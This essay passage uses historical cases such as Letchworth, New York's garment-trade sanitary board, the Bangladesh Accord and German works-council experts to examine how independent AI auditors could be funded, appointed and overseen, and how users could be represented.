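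The trust removed one of the main problems at Pullman. A worker who lost a job at the chocolate factory did not also have the company as a landlord, and the company could not use the rents to make up for a bad year. But tenants still depended on the trustees' judgement. *A Study in Housing Reform* mentions gardening lectures for tenants, but no vote on who ran the estate. Members of the Cadbury family have continued to serve as trustees, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees Bournville Village Trust* lists Mark Cadbury and William Cadbury among the present nine.

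A developer could endow an auditor in the same way, which would secure the auditor's income but not its access to new models.

### Letchworth and its investors

Ebenezer Howard, who invented the garden city, wanted residents to run their own town. Under his original plan, which O'Sullivan describes in *Letchworth*, trustees would own the land on the residents' behalf and an elected council would manage the town. As the land became more valuable, rents would rise, and the trustees would use the money to repay the town's debts and pay for local welfare.

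Howard's colleagues changed the plan before they bought any land. In 1901 a barrister, Ralph Neville, and a surveyor, Thomas Adams, took leading posts in the association promoting the idea. They thought investors would not put money into a town with that structure, so the association set up the company with the 5 percent limit on dividends. By the town's formal opening the company had still raised only £40,000, less than half of what it wanted to start with, and for over ten years there was no money for public buildings or shops.

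The tenants also had reasons to depart from Howard's plan. They could take a ten-year lease, after which the rent could rise with the value of the land, or a 99-year lease at a fixed rent. Almost all chose the 99-year lease, which was sensible for each household but meant that the community gained little income from rising land values.

After the Second World War the company dropped its promises to the town. In 1949 it changed its rules so that if the company closed, the town would receive only 10 percent of any surplus instead of all of it. By 1956 it had also removed the limit on dividends. The shares were now worth much more, and in 1960 Hotel York, a company that had sold all its hotels, bought control and soon began to auction parts of the estate. The local council persuaded Parliament to pass an Act in 1962 that transferred the estate to a public corporation, which had to pay the company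 more than £3 million in compensation. A charity has owned the estate since 1995, and residents elect six of its thirty governors.

Neville and Adams may have been right that Howard's version would never have raised the money. But their company could rewrite its own rules, and the residents had no vote on the changes. An AI auditing body would run the same risk if the companies funding it could later amend its charter.

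### A joint board for the garment trade

Garment workers in New York got representatives on the body that inspected their workplaces. About 60,000 cloakmakers went on strike there in 1910. According to Labor Arts' *Garment Workers Strike, 1910*, the settlement, known as the Protocol of Peace, limited the working week to six days and 54 hours, abolished work at home and set up a system for arbitrating disputes. In return, the workers gave up the right to strike while the agreement lasted. *Protocol of Peace*, an encyclopedia article, calls the result a union-inspired regulation of the business and "a business-inspired regulation of the unions".

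The settlement also created the Joint Board of Sanitary Control to deal with health and safety in the shops. Labor Arts records that workers, employers and the public all had representatives on it, and that its director was a physician, George Price. Price thus answered to a board that included workers' representatives, while the company doctor at Pullman had answered only to the company. The board also had members from outside the industry, unlike the committees in the Colorado plan.

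In 1911 the board published a survey of sanitary conditions in the cloak shops, with photographs. Bender's *Sweated work, weak bodies* reproduces one, of a tenement shop on East Fourth Street. The board opened a health centre for workers in 1914 and a dental clinic in 1917. This work suggests that the board was active, but it does not show how much safer the shops became.

The board's authority covered only the trades that had signed up. The 1910 agreement was for cloaks, suits and skirts, so it did not cover the Triangle factory, which made shirtwaists and where a fire killed 146 people in March 1911. That September, the state commission that investigated factories after the fire hired Price to take charge of its inspections, according to its report, which Famous Trials reproduces. The state could therefore use an expert from one trade's joint board in other trades. AI has few experienced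 auditors, and a small scheme that trained some could likewise supply experts for use beyond the scheme.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Many Western brands had relied on factory monitoring that they controlled. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor-rights group that took part in the talks, Gap discussed a safety agreement with unions and campaigners in 2011. In October 2012 Gap decided to continue with its own program instead.

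Within weeks of the collapse, brands began to sign the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the contract had 40 brand and retailer signatories at the start and 220 by July 2015.

The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. A steering committee chose the chief inspector and set the salary. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee, up to three each, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. The inspector could not work for any brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence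 of misconduct or incompetence.

Suppose an inspector found that a factory's columns could not safely hold the machines on its upper floors. The contract set out what had to happen:

1. The inspector immediately warned the managers, the workers' representatives, the steering committee and the unions, and ordered a repair plan.
2. The brands had to make the factory respect the workers' right to stay out of the building without losing pay.
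3. Within two weeks the inspector wrote a report for the factory, its workers' representatives, the brands and the committee. The public received it within six weeks of its completion at the latest.
4. The brands that bought from the factory had to make it carry out the repairs by a fixed date. They also had to agree prices, or find some other way, to make the repairs affordable.
5. If the factory closed for the work, the brands had to require it to go on paying its workers for up to six months.
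6. If the factory refused to take part, each brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
7. If a brand did not do its share, a union could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The audited factory neither chose nor paid the inspector. The brands paid, but no brand could dismiss an inspector for reporting that its supplier was dangerous. Workers could also raise safety concerns with the inspector in confidence, without going through their employer.

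### What the Accord achieved

By December 2017 the engineers had inspected 1,800 facilities and identified more than 118,500 hazards, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. Factories had fixed nearly 80 percent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. But with less than six months left in the contract, only 500 factories, just over a quarter, had finished at least 90 percent of their repairs.

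IndustriALL is one of the two union federations that signed the Accord, so it had a reason to present the results favorably. The figures also measure repairs rather than lives saved, and there is no matched group of factories outside the scheme for comparison. Still, the inspectors' reports were public, and physical repairs such as fire doors are easier to check than a company's promise to take safety seriously.

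The unions used the arbitration clause twice. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that they brought cases against two global fashion brands in July and October 2016. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that the claims could go ahead, but kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled within five months, before the hearing planned for March 2018, so the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the contract.

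One of the brands agreed to pay $2.3 million. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand*, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of less than $13,400 each, and the rest was for a union-run fund to support workers. IndustriALL reported that many of the brand's suppliers had completed only about half of their repairs, and that serious structural and fire hazards remained.

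The workers' side had forced a large foreign company to pay for repairs, although the settlement alone did not make those factories safe. Tenants at Pullman and applicants in New York had no comparable power. The scheme has continued under a successor agreement with over 200 companies that also covers Pakistan, according to the International Accord's *Accord Signatory Monitoring Report Bangladesh Safety Agreement April 2024* (2024).

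In a version for hiring software, the employers that buy it could jointly pay an inspector to examine the vendors' tools, and applicants' representatives would hold half the seats on the committee that chose the inspector. If a vendor did not fix a biased tool, the employers would have to stop using it. Employers would probably not volunteer for this, since brands signed the Accord only after more than a thousand people had died.

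### An expert for the works council

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and a say in some of the employer's decisions. The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021), the bill behind that year's amendment to the Works Constitution Act, described the councils as giving employees a democratic part in decisions that affect them.

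A works council could already bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but only if it needed one. For computer systems, the council first had to consider whether the firm's own specialists or the technical literature could answer its questions. Since the amendment, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the employer cannot dispute the need. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the cost and the scope of the work, and if they cannot, the council can go to a labor court.

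The expert cannot block a system, but the council may be able to. Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, warns in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that any AI system that could monitor employees' performance or behaviour, even in theory, is subject to compulsory co-determination. The employer then needs the council's consent. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

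Suppose a German call centre wants software that scores how friendly its staff sound. The works council's expert tests it and finds that it gives lower scores to people with strong regional accents. The council can refuse consent until the employer removes the scores from pay decisions. A New York auditor who found the same bias in a hiring tool could only report it. The German expert's report might never become public, but it would go directly to the council, which could delay the software.

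BVAU, an association of companies' employment lawyers, complained to the Bundestag that negotiations over such systems already took immense effort, and that the new right could add to it. It said the result was often just an agreement not to use any data that could reveal an employee's performance or behaviour. BVAU offered this as an example of waste, but many employees would consider it a good result. These agreements also suggest that works councils could win real limits on software even before the amendment, so it is hard to say how much the experts have added.

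The right depends on having a works council, which many German workplaces lack. It also belongs to the staff, which excludes rejected applicants. Applicants may benefit indirectly, because works councils have a say over an employer's guidelines for selecting people. According to a guide by the DGB, Germany's main trade union federation, these guidelines are one of three areas where the amendment strengthened councils' rights over AI. But a council might care more about promotions for existing staff than about applicants.

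### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The plan is modeled on the German association that became TÜV. More than twenty entrepreneurs founded it to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

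Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million, based on leading companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They say it is close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would grow with the industry, but companies would have a reason to classify AI spending as something else. If a company that spent $100 billion called half of it ordinary cloud computing, its contribution would fall from $50 million to $25 million.

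An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum requirements for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. The table compares the plan with the two working schemes that have the clearest rules.

| | Bangladesh Accord (2013) | German works council's expert | Proposed AI fund |
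|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The brands, according to how much they buy | The employer | AI companies, according to what they spend |
| Who appoints | A committee of brands and unions with a neutral chair | The works council, after agreeing terms with the employer | The fund |
| Who sees the findings | The factory, its workers' representatives, the brands, the unions and then the public | The works council | Left open |
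| Who can dismiss | The committee, for misconduct or incompetence | The works council | The fund |
| Who can enforce | Brands against factories, and unions against brands | The works council, if the system needs its consent | Left open |

The fund would stop a developer from punishing an assessor by taking its business elsewhere. But developers share an interest in lenient tests, and a fund that depended on all of them might choose assessors who upset none of them. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. They offer civil society "input", whereas the unions had as many seats as the brands on the Accord's committee. We can learn little about this risk from the Gujarat experiment, because the factories did not pay into its pool.

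The loss of one large contributor could also badly damage the fund. Suppose three companies paid in $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the largest withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose half its income. The Accord depended less on any single brand because it had many members and capped each member's payment. An AI fund could not copy this because there are only a few frontier developers. It could instead keep a reserve, or a law could make the payments compulsory.

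A fund would not immediately increase the number of competent assessors. With four assessors and five developers, rotation would soon bring the same assessor back to the same developer. But a steady income would let assessors hire and train staff without waiting for the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest ways to protect secrets, such as encrypted analysis and sealed computing environments where assessors can test a model but can't copy it.

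### Who would oversee the auditors

Somebody outside the fund would have to notice if it chose badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit overseer that would resemble the board Congress created after Enron's collapse. Congress funded that board with a compulsory fee on listed companies and had the Securities and Exchange Commission appoint its members. The companies therefore pay for the board but cannot choose its members or stop paying when they dislike its work. Manheim and colleagues want a standing board that would write standards for AI audits and revise them as the technology changed.

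A public overseer would also need skilled staff, and might have to hire them away from the auditors. But it could recheck a few audits at random, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, instead of repeating them all.

Industry could capture an overseer as well as a fund, particularly if the overseer's staff hoped to work for developers later. Politicians could weaken the overseer by cutting its budget or appointing people who did not believe in its task. A guaranteed fee would help with the budget but not the appointments. One administration or industry would find it harder to take over if different bodies, possibly including users' organisations, appointed the members.

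### Who would speak for users

The cloakmakers and the Bangladeshi garment workers had unions, and German employees can elect a works council. A chatbot may have millions of users, most of whom have never met. Job applicants rejected with the help of software may not even know they have anything in common.

Existing organisations could represent some users. An association of blind people could tell a fund which mistakes in reading medicine labels matter most and ask for a test of them. It would know much less about teenagers who confide in a chatbot, so a board would need several such groups. Their leaders would answer to their own members, not to users in general, and developers might try to win them over with donations. The board could require the groups to disclose any industry money and give up their seats if it became a large part of their income.

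Elections would give representatives a clearer mandate, but they would be hard to run. The developer holds the customer list and would have to share it or organise the vote itself. The rejected applicant is not on that list. If few people voted, a small organised group or the developer's staff could decide the result.

A third possibility is to choose a panel of users and applicants by lot and pay them for their time. Nobody could lobby the members before the draw. They would know little about AI at first, but the companies could pay for them to have their own expert, as the German rule suggests. Most would not work for the developer, so they would have less to fear from it than the miners' representatives in Colorado had from their employer.

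Whoever represented users would also need a way to make a company respond. Under the Bangladesh Accord, the unions were parties to the contract and could take a brand to arbitration, while campaign groups could sign only as witnesses. A users' panel that could only give advice would be in the same position as the campaign groups. Even the right to bring a case would be of limited use without money for lawyers. IndustriALL credits both Bangladesh settlements to lawyers who represented the unions for free, but a panel of strangers could not count on such help, so the fund would have to pay its legal costs too.
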